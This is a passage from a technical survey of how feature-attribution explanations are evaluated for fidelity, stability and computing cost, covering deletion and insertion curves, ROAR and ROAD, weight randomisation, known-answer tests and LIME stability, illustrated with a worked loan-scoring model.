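Among rankings of the four features, "history first" gives the best possible score on deletion and the Shapley order gives the best possible score on insertion, but no ranking is best on both. The joint effect causes this conflict, as it did between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

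Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that a single ranking picks out the best features at every size only if the best set of n features always lies inside the best set of n + 1. The loan model does not meet this condition, because the best pair to keep is delinquency and inquiries, which gives 5.5, while the best three are history, utilisation and delinquency, which give 7 and leave out inquiries. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many real models, and point out that anyone who presents a single heatmap of importance assumes it.

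Removing the lowest-ranked features first produces the insertion curve in reverse, provided the replacement values are the same. Researchers call the two removal orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first", and many now run both. *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports the difference between the two areas on 1,000 images. It replaces pixels with the mean colour, a choice fixed in advance, then repeats the test with blurred pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 per cent of the text at each step and counts how often the predicted class flips.

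Researchers repeat the test with several replacements because the choice of replacement can change which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 images and 11 kinds of replacement. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement used.

They also proved that the problem arises for a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 10, and another has weight 5 and value 1. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the first matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the first shifts the score by 0.5 on average, and adding it to the second shifts the score by 2.5, so the second matters more. When features are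 set to zero, occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible deletion score on a linear model. When noise is added instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, get the best possible score. All six methods describe the linear model correctly, but they measure different things about it.

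The choice of replacement matters less when the methods differ a lot. Møller and colleagues compared three methods on one network, using noise, zeros and blur as replacements. The scores changed, in one case from 0.47 to 0.26, but the methods ranked in the same order each time.

A random ranking of the input features is a useful control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses one to test heatmaps for networks that inspect semiconductor wafers. On one convolutional network, the heatmaps had a deletion area of 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 of a random ranking. On a small vision transformer, heatmaps built from attention weights did better than random, with 0.221 against 0.480. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), the average insertion scores of SHAP and of MAPLE, another model-agnostic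 method, were worse than the random control. Scoring worse than random may mean that the explanations are poor, or that the model's output is unreliable on half-empty inputs.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A network trained on ordinary photographs can fail on one with most of its pixels greyed out because it has never seen such an image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while a network trained afresh on the altered photographs reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network's accuracy fell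 mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue, in Picard and colleagues' summary, that a model's response to such inputs depends on its built-in tendencies and its random initial weights, which are not what people take an explanation to be about.

Picard and colleagues measured an altered image's strangeness as its distance, in the network's inner layers, from the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. This also explains why insertion rankings hardly change when the replacement does, a result that had looked reassuring. An insertion curve starts from an empty image, so the best-scoring methods are those that bring the image close to the training data in the fewest steps.

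Better replacements help only partly. Among those Picard and colleagues tried, the ones that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the gap with a realistic image generator can restore the feature being tested. If a model recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator will replace the missing snow with more snow, and the test will miss the feature that mattered. Picard and colleagues instead compute an artificial image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero. This gives a better trade-off than the usual replacements, but the tester has to compute a new image for every model.

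#### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, the tester computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a network from scratch on the modified training images. The faster accuracy falls as the share of replaced pixels grows, the better the method. Because the new network has learned that the mean colour carries no information, a drop in accuracy should reflect missing information.

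The first check of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features on top. As features were removed in that order, accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all the useless features were gone.

They then tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections, with five training runs for each setting, for a total of 1,350 trained networks. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

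This was the best-known result about fidelity for some years, but ROAR has several weaknesses. Hooker and colleagues noted that the retrained network is not the one the explanations describe, and that if two features carry the same information, accuracy may hold until both are removed. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, and had to use a dataset of tiny images because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

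A subtler weakness lies in the shape of the hole. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) remarks that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked this out. Suppose that the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, the tester greys it out, and the retrained network reads the answer from the side on which the grey patch lies. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad mark. With C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels, x′ for the altered image and I for mutual information (how much one quantity tells about another), they split the outcome as

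I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last term cancels the second if the missing pixels can't be identified from the altered image, and is zero if they are obvious, as when they are replaced with a fixed grey.

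Their replacement for ROAR, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore disguises the missing pixels by filling each one with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise. With the leak reduced, retraining no longer changed the results much, so they dropped it and saved up to 99 per cent of the computation. Rankings from the two removal orders also came to agree. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still reports ROAD in both orders, alongside an ordinary deletion test. ROAR is now used mainly where retraining takes little computation, for example on small tables of data.

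*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently give better scores to blurry attributions. An earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) is consistent with this bias. A detailed heatmap method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, but matched it once its own maps were blurred. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the model, so the improvement came from how the test scores heatmaps.

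#### Fine-tuning on random gaps

A newer fix, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), keeps some retraining but separates it from the explanations. The tester fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. This model is then used to test every explanation method, and because the missing parts were random, it cannot have learned to extract information from a method's masks. During the test, the tester removes a random portion of the top-ranked features, never exceeding the limit used in fine-tuning.

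To see whether this works, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each with noise, so the correct order of the six versions is known. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order when removing the most relevant pixels first. Signs are adjusted so that 1 means the correct order and −1 its exact reverse. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs, and R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes random portions without fine-tuning.

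| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Surprisingly, the noisier versions of Grad-CAM usually scored better under ROAR. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the leak through the mask and possibly to training runs that failed to converge. F-Fidelity did best overall, though 0.60 is far from perfect. When the tester kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others, all four tests recovered the order on both image collections. On a set of film-review sentences, plain removal did as well as the repairs. The unfamiliar-input problem therefore seems to depend a good deal on the data and the removal order.

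The experiment is also easier than real use, because telling an explanation from a noisy copy of itself is easier than ranking two different methods. The order it treats as correct assumes that the starting explanation was faithful. F-Fidelity shares one of ROAR's limits, since the fine-tuned model is not quite the model that the explanations describe.

### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. In a second check, they trained the network on shuffled labels, so that there was no real link between images and labels to learn. The best-known method to fail was guided backpropagation, whose crisp outlines of objects barely changed when the upper layers became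 random. Its heatmaps had looked convincing because they traced the edges in the picture, which a simple edge filter also does.

The check exposes explanations that ignore the model, but passing it is weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that draws a new random heatmap each time passes perfectly. Binder and colleagues made this objection in 2023 and added that when only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the untouched lower layers still tend to dominate the output, so even a faithful explanation should keep some of its shape. They concluded that the check is unfit for ranking methods. Hedström and colleagues replied in 2024 with two repaired versions. One averages over noisy copies to reduce the influence of noise in the heatmaps. The other measures how much more complex the explanations become once the whole network is random, which avoids comparing heatmaps with each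 other. The repairs make the measurement steadier, but passing still shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, which is necessary for fidelity but far from sufficient.

Møller and colleagues computed the rank correlation between heatmaps from the original and the randomised network, where a value near zero is a pass. Integrated gradients scored 0.016, RISE −0.017 and the plain gradient 0.075, although these three methods' deletion and insertion results varied widely. Their own method, a learned explainer, scored 0.051. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the explainer sees only the network's inner values, which change when the weights do. The check is still worth running on a new method, because failing it is a reason to reject the method.

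### Tests with a known answer

The tests described so far have no correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can supply one by generating the data themselves, by planting a feature they know the model will use, or by explaining a model that people can read.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 features, of which only the first five or six affected the label, and trained a network on each table. The paper then compared the attributions from five methods with those implied by the formula that had produced the labels. On a linear formula, LIME's rank correlation with the correct attributions was 0.70, just behind the 0.71 of Katakam's own gradient-based method. On a formula with products of features, LIME fell to 0.23, while SHAP reached 0.47 and Katakam's method 0.53. On two real tables, of incomes and of credit-card defaults, the ROAR scores of the same five methods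 differed by less than 0.01, too little to tell them apart. Comparison with known attributions therefore separated the methods much more clearly. It also tests explanations of single predictions, whereas ROAR tests a ranking averaged over the whole data set.

The sharpness depends on what Katakam counted as the right answer. For the non-linear formulas, he multiplied each feature's gradient by its distance from the mean. On the loan model, with the approved applicant as the reference, this calculation gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the Shapley values of 2 and 2 for history and utilisation would count as errors. Part of SHAP's deficit on products of features may therefore come from a different definition of importance, and Katakam's own method has the same form as the calculation he used for the right answers.

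The answer key also describes the formula behind the data, which the network may not have learned. Katakam's networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random errors he had put into the labels, but misclassified 8 to 16 per cent of new cases. They may well have used features that carry no real information, and an explanation that correctly identified those features would receive a lower score. Katakam reduces the problem by scoring explanations only for cases that the network classified correctly.

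In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested two heatmap methods on computer-generated mammograms in which they knew the position of every lesion. One method's heatmaps matched the lesions much better than the other's. They count this as plausibility, not fidelity, because a detector can find lesions using signs other than the lesions themselves.

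Testers can close this gap between the data and the model by planting a shortcut. They add a small mark to the training images of one class, train a network, and confirm that moving the mark changes the prediction. An explanation that fails to highlight the mark is then wrong about the model, even if it describes the picture correctly. Shortcuts that nobody planted are harder to use this way. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes face-recognition networks that tended to classify people wearing neckties as not smiling. Such a network clearly responds to something associated with neckties, but nobody knows in advance how much the tie itself contributes to any one prediction.

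When a model is readable, explanations of it can be checked against its rules or weights. Stefanowski reports an experiment of this kind by Riccardo Guidotti, in which explanation methods that return rules failed to recover all the features in the model's rules as the number of features grew. Attribution methods missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weights. When features act jointly, as in the loan model, even a readable formula does not determine which attributions are correct.

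Known-answer tests are good for ruling out a method. If it misses the one mark that a small network relies on, or attributes a formula's output to a feature the formula never uses, there is little reason to trust it on a larger model. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work on real models, because they have many overlapping features and a planted mark is usually a stronger and simpler cue than the ones they combine. Stefanowski also notes a shortage of well-prepared benchmark data labelled with the expected explanations.

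### Whether the tests are reliable

With so many fidelity metrics in use, researchers began to evaluate the metrics themselves. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. One of these, a measure of agreement between judges, was used to measure how consistently the same explanation method scores best across images. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity, and Rong and colleagues describe the agreement among them as alarmingly low. The LATEC benchmark later found disagreement among metrics on a larger scale.

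Later work looked for a standard that does not depend on agreement. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) counted how often a metric gives a faithful explanation a better score than a random one. MetaQuantus (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) makes small and then drastic changes to the input or the model's weights. A reliable metric should give nearly the same score after the small changes and a clearly different one after the drastic changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) used decision trees, for which they could work out the correct explanations, and concluded that current fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

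These studies justify distrust of any single fidelity score, but disagreement between metrics is weaker evidence of error than it looks. Rong and colleagues, and later Zheng and colleagues, treat agreement between the rankings from both removal orders as a sign of a good test. On the loan model, the two orders rank the Shapley values and "history first" in opposite ways, even though every figure is exact, no mask leaks information and the formula is valid for every input. A test designed to make the orders agree on this model would hide the same difference that separates comprehensiveness from sufficiency.

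A published score is easiest to interpret when the study states which claim it tests, which replacement it used and how a random ranking scored. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions, because changing the reference or replacement can change the result as much as changing the method.

### Methods trained on the curve that judges them

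Some methods do well on a test because they compute nearly what the test measures. Sarpong and Commey note that a method built to be additive trivially passes a test of additivity. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that value zeroing, which sets the inner values for a word to zero and measures the effect, should in theory set the upper limit on deletion tests that measure changes in probability. The paper counts flipped predictions instead, which weakens that advantage.

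Møller and colleagues train an explainer, Ra-NEM, while keeping the network it explains fixed. At each training step they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjust the explainer to raise the probability of the original class. They score the method by the area under its insertion curve, using blur, minus the area under its deletion curve, using zeros. Averaged over four image networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients.

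Training a method for the test is sensible if one accepts the curves as the definition of fidelity, but it did not guarantee first place. Ra-NEM came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that the explainer's heatmaps are sometimes wrong because, once trained, it predicts them without testing anything on the image itself. They argue that using several replacements and a random number of pixels protects against overfitting to one version of the test.

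The supporting evidence for Ra-NEM is less independent of its training than it appears. Ra-NEM reportedly stays ahead when removed pixels are replaced with noise, zeros or blur, but it was trained with the same three replacements. Another test measured the smallest share of the picture that must be removed to change the prediction. On one network, this was 17 per cent for Ra-NEM and 24 per cent for RISE, again with zeros as the replacement. Picard and colleagues found that most of an insertion score comes from unfamiliar images, so a network trained to raise that score could learn which pixels trigger a class on a blurred background. These may differ from the pixels the model relied on in the intact photograph.

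None of these experiments shows whether Ra-NEM does this. A test with a mark planted as a shortcut in the network's training data could, because the explainer's only information about the mark would come from what the explained network had learned from it. If Ra-NEM highlighted the mark for a network that relied on it and ignored the mark for a network trained without the shortcut, its high scores would be much stronger evidence of fidelity.

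## What it means for an explanation to be stable

A stability test compares explanations with each other, not with the model as a fidelity test does. A tester can therefore measure stability without knowing the correct explanation. The result is easy to interpret only if one thing varies at a time.

| Kind of stability | Held fixed | Varies | What instability means for a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
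| Run-to-run | model, input | random numbers the method draws | she asks for the reasons again and gets different ones |
| Input | model | the input, slightly | a neighbour with almost the same record gets different reasons |
| Retraining | input, training data | random seed of the training run | the lender retrains the model and her reasons change |

Researchers use "stability", "robustness" and "consistency" for all three kinds, and some definitions combine two of them. Khadka and colleagues define stability to cover both noise in the input and a new sampling seed, so a low score under their definition could come from either.

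### Running the method again

Explanations differ between runs when the method relies on random sampling. Plain gradients and exact Shapley values use no random numbers, so they are the same on every run. LIME could also be exact on the loan model, which has only sixteen combinations of features to query. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations, so LIME queries a random sample of altered copies, and each run fits its linear model to a different sample.

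Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs. They trained a random forest of 500 decision trees on a standard data set of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. They then ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, using 1,000 altered copies per run and keeping the top five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

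To put a number on this, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The table gives the average over all pairs among 20 runs, for the tumour and for a hospital patient. The model for the patient is a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, or 600 inputs. Zhou and colleagues proposed S-LIME as a remedy.

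| Features compared | LIME, tumour | S-LIME, tumour | LIME, patient | S-LIME, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the tumour, the same two features always ranked highest, but their order varied. An average of 0.61 for the top feature corresponds to one of them ranking first in 15 runs and the other in 5. The patient's explanations were much less stable. LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.25, the value for two lists of five features that share only two.

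Near-ties cause most of this. LIME usually picks features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with whatever the linear model has not yet accounted for. When two candidates are close, the random sample decides which one wins. S-LIME therefore tests each choice before accepting it. If ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the measured correlations of the two leading candidates, n is the number of altered copies and s² is the variance of the difference between the candidates from copy to copy, the choice stands only if

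ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z · √(2s²/n)

where z depends on how often the user will tolerate a reversal. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have sampling error of its own. If the lead is too small, S-LIME draws more copies and starts again. Halving the lead quadruples the number of copies needed, so Zhou and colleagues set a cap of 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient.

They need a cap because no sample size can separate features that are exactly tied. In the loan model, history and utilisation tie at 2 each. If a notice has room for three reasons, a sampled version of LIME would list delinquency, inquiries and, by chance, either history or utilisation. A fixed random seed would make the notice repeatable, but the choice would be just as arbitrary, so it would be more honest to report the tie.

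Other remedies also have drawbacks. Drawing more copies takes longer because, as *BayLIME* (2020) points out, queries to the model take up most of the running time. *BayLIME* instead combines the sample with prior knowledge about the features, which introduces bias if that knowledge is wrong. Zafar and Khan avoided random copies by using training records similar to the input. This gives the same explanation every time, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the fit may be poor where there are few training records.

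The measure also affects how stable LIME appears. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports cosine similarities between 0.98 and 0.999 for ordinary LIME on eight data sets, including the tumours. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of attributions are proportional, and it depends mostly on the large attributions. The lists 10, 9, 1, 0 and 9, 10, 0, 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank different features first and third. The overlap of the top features is therefore a better measure for someone who has to name the main reasons.

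Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, use one index to measure the stability of the choice of features and another for the size of their coefficients. The first is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The second is the share of pairs of runs in which the 95 per cent confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over features. They tested both on a model trained on Italian loan applications, running LIME ten times on one borrower. The indices were high with well-chosen settings and revealed the inconsistency between runs when the settings were bad. Calculating them took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. However, a high value of the second index does not show that the coefficients are close, because imprecise estimates have wide confidence intervals, which overlap easily.

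Agreement between runs also doesn't measure fidelity. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's test on handwritten digits, LIME's explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.98 between runs, but its linear model had an R² of only 0.24. Visani and colleagues also warn that stable LIME explanations may not match the model closely.

Gan, Mao and colleagues argue in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) that an attribution should come with a measure of its uncertainty. Their method adds noise to the input many times, explains each noisy copy, and counts how often a feature's attribution exceeds a threshold. If the median attribution were no higher than the threshold, each copy's attribution would exceed it with probability at most 1/2, so all ten out of ten would do so with probability at most 1/1,024. The count requires no assumption about how the attributions are distributed. It combines sampling noise with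 variation in the input, so it does not show how much each contributes.

### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation of one input should remain roughly valid nearby, since people use it to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate. Let φ(x) be the list of attributions for input x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list treated as a vector. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a distance ε:

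L(x) = max_{‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

For the plain gradient on the loan formula, L is 4. Lowering utilisation by 0.1, for example, lowers the gradient for history, which is 4u, by 0.4. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, leaves out the division:

SENS(x) = max_{‖x − x′‖ ≤ r} ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most r, is 0.4 for the same gradient when r = 0.1. It cannot exceed r times the Lipschitz estimate for the same radius, and random sampling estimates it reliably.

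Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use proportional changes, so that they can compare methods whose attributions are on different scales. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max_{x′} ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

where the divisions inside the bars are feature by feature, x′ is a nearby input with the same predicted class, and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability, despite the name. Relative representation stability replaces the inputs in the divisor with the values in one of the model's inner layers. Relative output stability replaces the divisor with the change in the model's log-odds. One drawback of proportional changes is that an attribution that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one that rises from 2 to 4.

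Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that none of the explanation methods they tested was fully stable. In one example, a photograph of a bull mastiff and a slightly altered copy looked the same to the eye. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient heatmaps were very different. Model-agnostic methods were generally less stable than gradient methods.

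Part of that gap may come from sampling. If LIME draws new random copies for each input, the difference between two explanations includes run-to-run noise, which does not shrink as the inputs get closer. Dividing this noise by a tiny distance can make the Lipschitz estimate arbitrarily large. Sampling is not the whole cause, though. Occlusion uses no random numbers, yet adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits also changed its explanations dramatically.

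Gan and colleagues report that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 how small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can greatly alter its explanation without changing the prediction. An attacker could use this to hide the real reasons for a model's prediction. In an example from Gan and colleagues, the network still classifies an image as an abacus after such an attack, but the heatmap has nothing to do with an abacus.

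This is possible because a prediction depends on the score's value, while a gradient depends on its slope. Suppose a lender's model added a ripple, 0.001·sin(1000u), to the loan score. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.001, but it adds cos(1000u) to the gradient for utilisation. A change of 0.003 in utilisation could move that gradient from 5 to 3 while the score changed by about 0.01. The gradient would give the correct slope at both points but would be useless for predicting the effect of paying off a credit card. The ripple would hardly change the result of occlusion.

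A theorem in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) traces some instability to the model being explained. For SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the Lipschitz constant of the explanation is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise that the method adds. A steeper model therefore has a weaker stability guarantee, even when the explanation method is the same.

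### A model with a sharp threshold

Suppose the lender replaces the joint term in the loan formula with a rule that adds 4 to the score if the applicant's history is shorter than two years and her utilisation is above 80 per cent. The refused applicant's utilisation is 80.5 per cent, and her otherwise identical neighbour's is 79.5 per cent. The lender refuses both.

| | Applicant | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
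| Score above the reference | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley values: history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | 0, 0, 3, 2.5 |
| Gradients, same order | 0, 0, 3, 2.5 | 0, 0, 3, 2.5 |

The gradients are perfectly stable between the two people, but they do not reflect the rule. The Shapley values differ by a distance of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. Dividing by the change in the input, which is 0.01, gives 283, and this ratio grows without limit as the two people approach the threshold from opposite sides. Dividing by the change in the score, which is 4, gives 0.71 however close they are. The Shapley values look unstable by the first ratio, but the second shows that they changed roughly in proportion to the model's output.

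Agarwal and colleagues proposed their new divisors for cases like this. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes, even if the predicted class stays the same. Their example is a small network that puts nearby points in the same class but represents some of them very differently in its inner layer.

Dividing by the change in the output can also mislead. If a second rule added 4 to the score whenever utilisation fell below 80 per cent, the two people would have the same score for different reasons. A faithful explanation would have to change while the output did not, so the ratio would become extremely large. The change in an inner layer might reflect the switch, but dividing by it requires access to the model and a choice of layer, and inner values can also change without affecting the output.

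The divisor can affect which methods look stable. On three tables of personal data, with 100 people and 50 altered copies of each, Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable when they divided by the change in the inner layer or the output. Scores that divided by the change in the input were lower for every method, because differences in the input strongly influence them. A stability score is hard to interpret unless the study names the divisor.

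*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a definition that avoids the threshold problem by requiring stability only under minor changes to unimportant features. Utilisation is important to the applicant, so her case would not count. But to apply the definition, a tester would already need to know which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

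A more practical approach is to query the model at both inputs. Resetting utilisation to the reference value lowers the applicant's score by 4 and leaves the neighbour's unchanged, so their explanations differ because the model treats the two inputs differently. If the model responded the same way to every such change at both inputs but the attributions still differed, the method would be at fault. The comparison also depends on the size of the change. With the ripple, the gradients correctly reflect a difference in how the model responds to tiny changes, but that difference almost disappears for large ones.

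Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for errors needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world may want only the features it uses consistently. They suggest that an explanation for this second purpose might have to be more stable than the model. Such an explanation necessarily leaves out something the model does. For the refused applicant, it could leave out the most useful fact, that a slightly lower balance would take 4 off her score.

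### Certified stability

Some researchers guarantee stability instead of measuring it, but they define it differently. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call a rationale stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more features are added to it. In one of their examples, an image network correctly labels a goldfish from a quarter of the picture, but labels it an axolotl when one more patch is included.

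Their certificate gives a number of features, r, that anyone can add to the rationale, in any combination, without changing the predicted class. To obtain it, they replace the model with its average over copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability λ. Adding a feature can affect only the copies in which it survives, so it changes each class's probability by at most λ. The gap between the two leading classes therefore closes by at most 2λ per feature, and the prediction holds for up to

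r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

added features, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up given the rationale. With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the formula gives 2.4, so the certificate covers two features. With λ above 1/2, it can't cover even one.

This guarantee is certain, but it applies only to the averaged model. Each prediction takes 64 queries to the original model in most of Xue and colleagues' experiments, and accuracy falls as λ gets smaller, especially for an older convolutional network. The certificates are also conservative. When the researchers searched for additions that changed the prediction, the rationale often withstood additions of up to half the image, far more than they could certify.

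Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, leave the original model in place and estimate a stability rate, which is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that preserve the prediction. They draw N additions at random and count how many preserve it. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

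N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 150 samples, the error is at most 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, however many features the model has. Reducing it to at most 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 samples. If the user only wants to confirm that failures are rare, 22 samples are enough. If all 22 preserve the prediction, the user can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most a tenth of additions would change it. Dropping the averaged model may leave a few harmful additions undetected, which matters if someone is looking for them.

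On images, Jin and colleagues found higher stability rates for LIME and SHAP than for gradient methods, while on short texts the methods were hard to tell apart. These results are compatible with LIME's low run-to-run scores because a certificate tests the model's response to one finished rationale, without running the explanation method again on the same input or a nearby one. It is closer to the sufficiency measure of fidelity, and a rationale that includes every feature passes automatically.

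### Retraining the model

A repeatable explanation method can still give different reasons after the lender retrains the model. Zhou and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in LIME: sampling, the user's settings and variation in the model. S-LIME addresses only sampling.

To measure retraining stability, a tester can train several models on the same data with different seeds, run the method several times on each, and split the variance of a feature's attribution into two parts:

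Var(φᵢ) = E[Var(φᵢ | model)] + Var(E[φᵢ | model])

The variation in explanations consists of the average variation between runs on the same model and the variation between models. Without repeated runs on each model, the tester could mistake sampling noise for an effect of retraining.

When explanations differ between models, the explanation method is not always at fault. Suppose the lender's records contain a second column, missed payments, that always has the same value as delinquency. One training run might produce a model that adds 3 for delinquency, and another might produce a model that adds 3 for missed payments. The two models give every applicant in the records the same score. The Shapley value of 3 belongs to delinquency in the first model and to missed payments in the second, and both explanations are correct. A method that always gave each column 1.5 would be more stable but wrong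 about both models.

If a clerk corrected only the delinquency column, the first model would lower the applicant's score by 3 and the second would not change it. An auditor who wants to know what the lender's training process tends to produce could reasonably average the attributions over many retrained models, but the applicant needs the attributions from the model the lender used to refuse her.

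## What an explanation costs to compute

An auditor who averages an applicant's attributions over 50 retrained models needs 50 training runs and 50 explanations. The applicant needs only one explanation, but its computing time depends heavily on the method. If a model with 30 features scores an applicant in one millisecond, computing a gradient takes about two milliseconds, while computing exact Shapley values takes 12 days.

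### Counting passes

A forward pass runs the model once on one input and returns a score. A backward pass works back from that score to compute its gradient with respect to every input feature at once. It takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, but the computer has to keep the forward pass's intermediate values in memory.

The table gives the number of passes needed for one explanation of a model with d features, using a single reference input. The user chooses the number of steps, masks, copies or orders, so the last column is only an example.

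| Method | Passes | With 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 + 1 |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | 50 + 50 (m = 50) |
| Occlusion | d + 1 forward | 31 |
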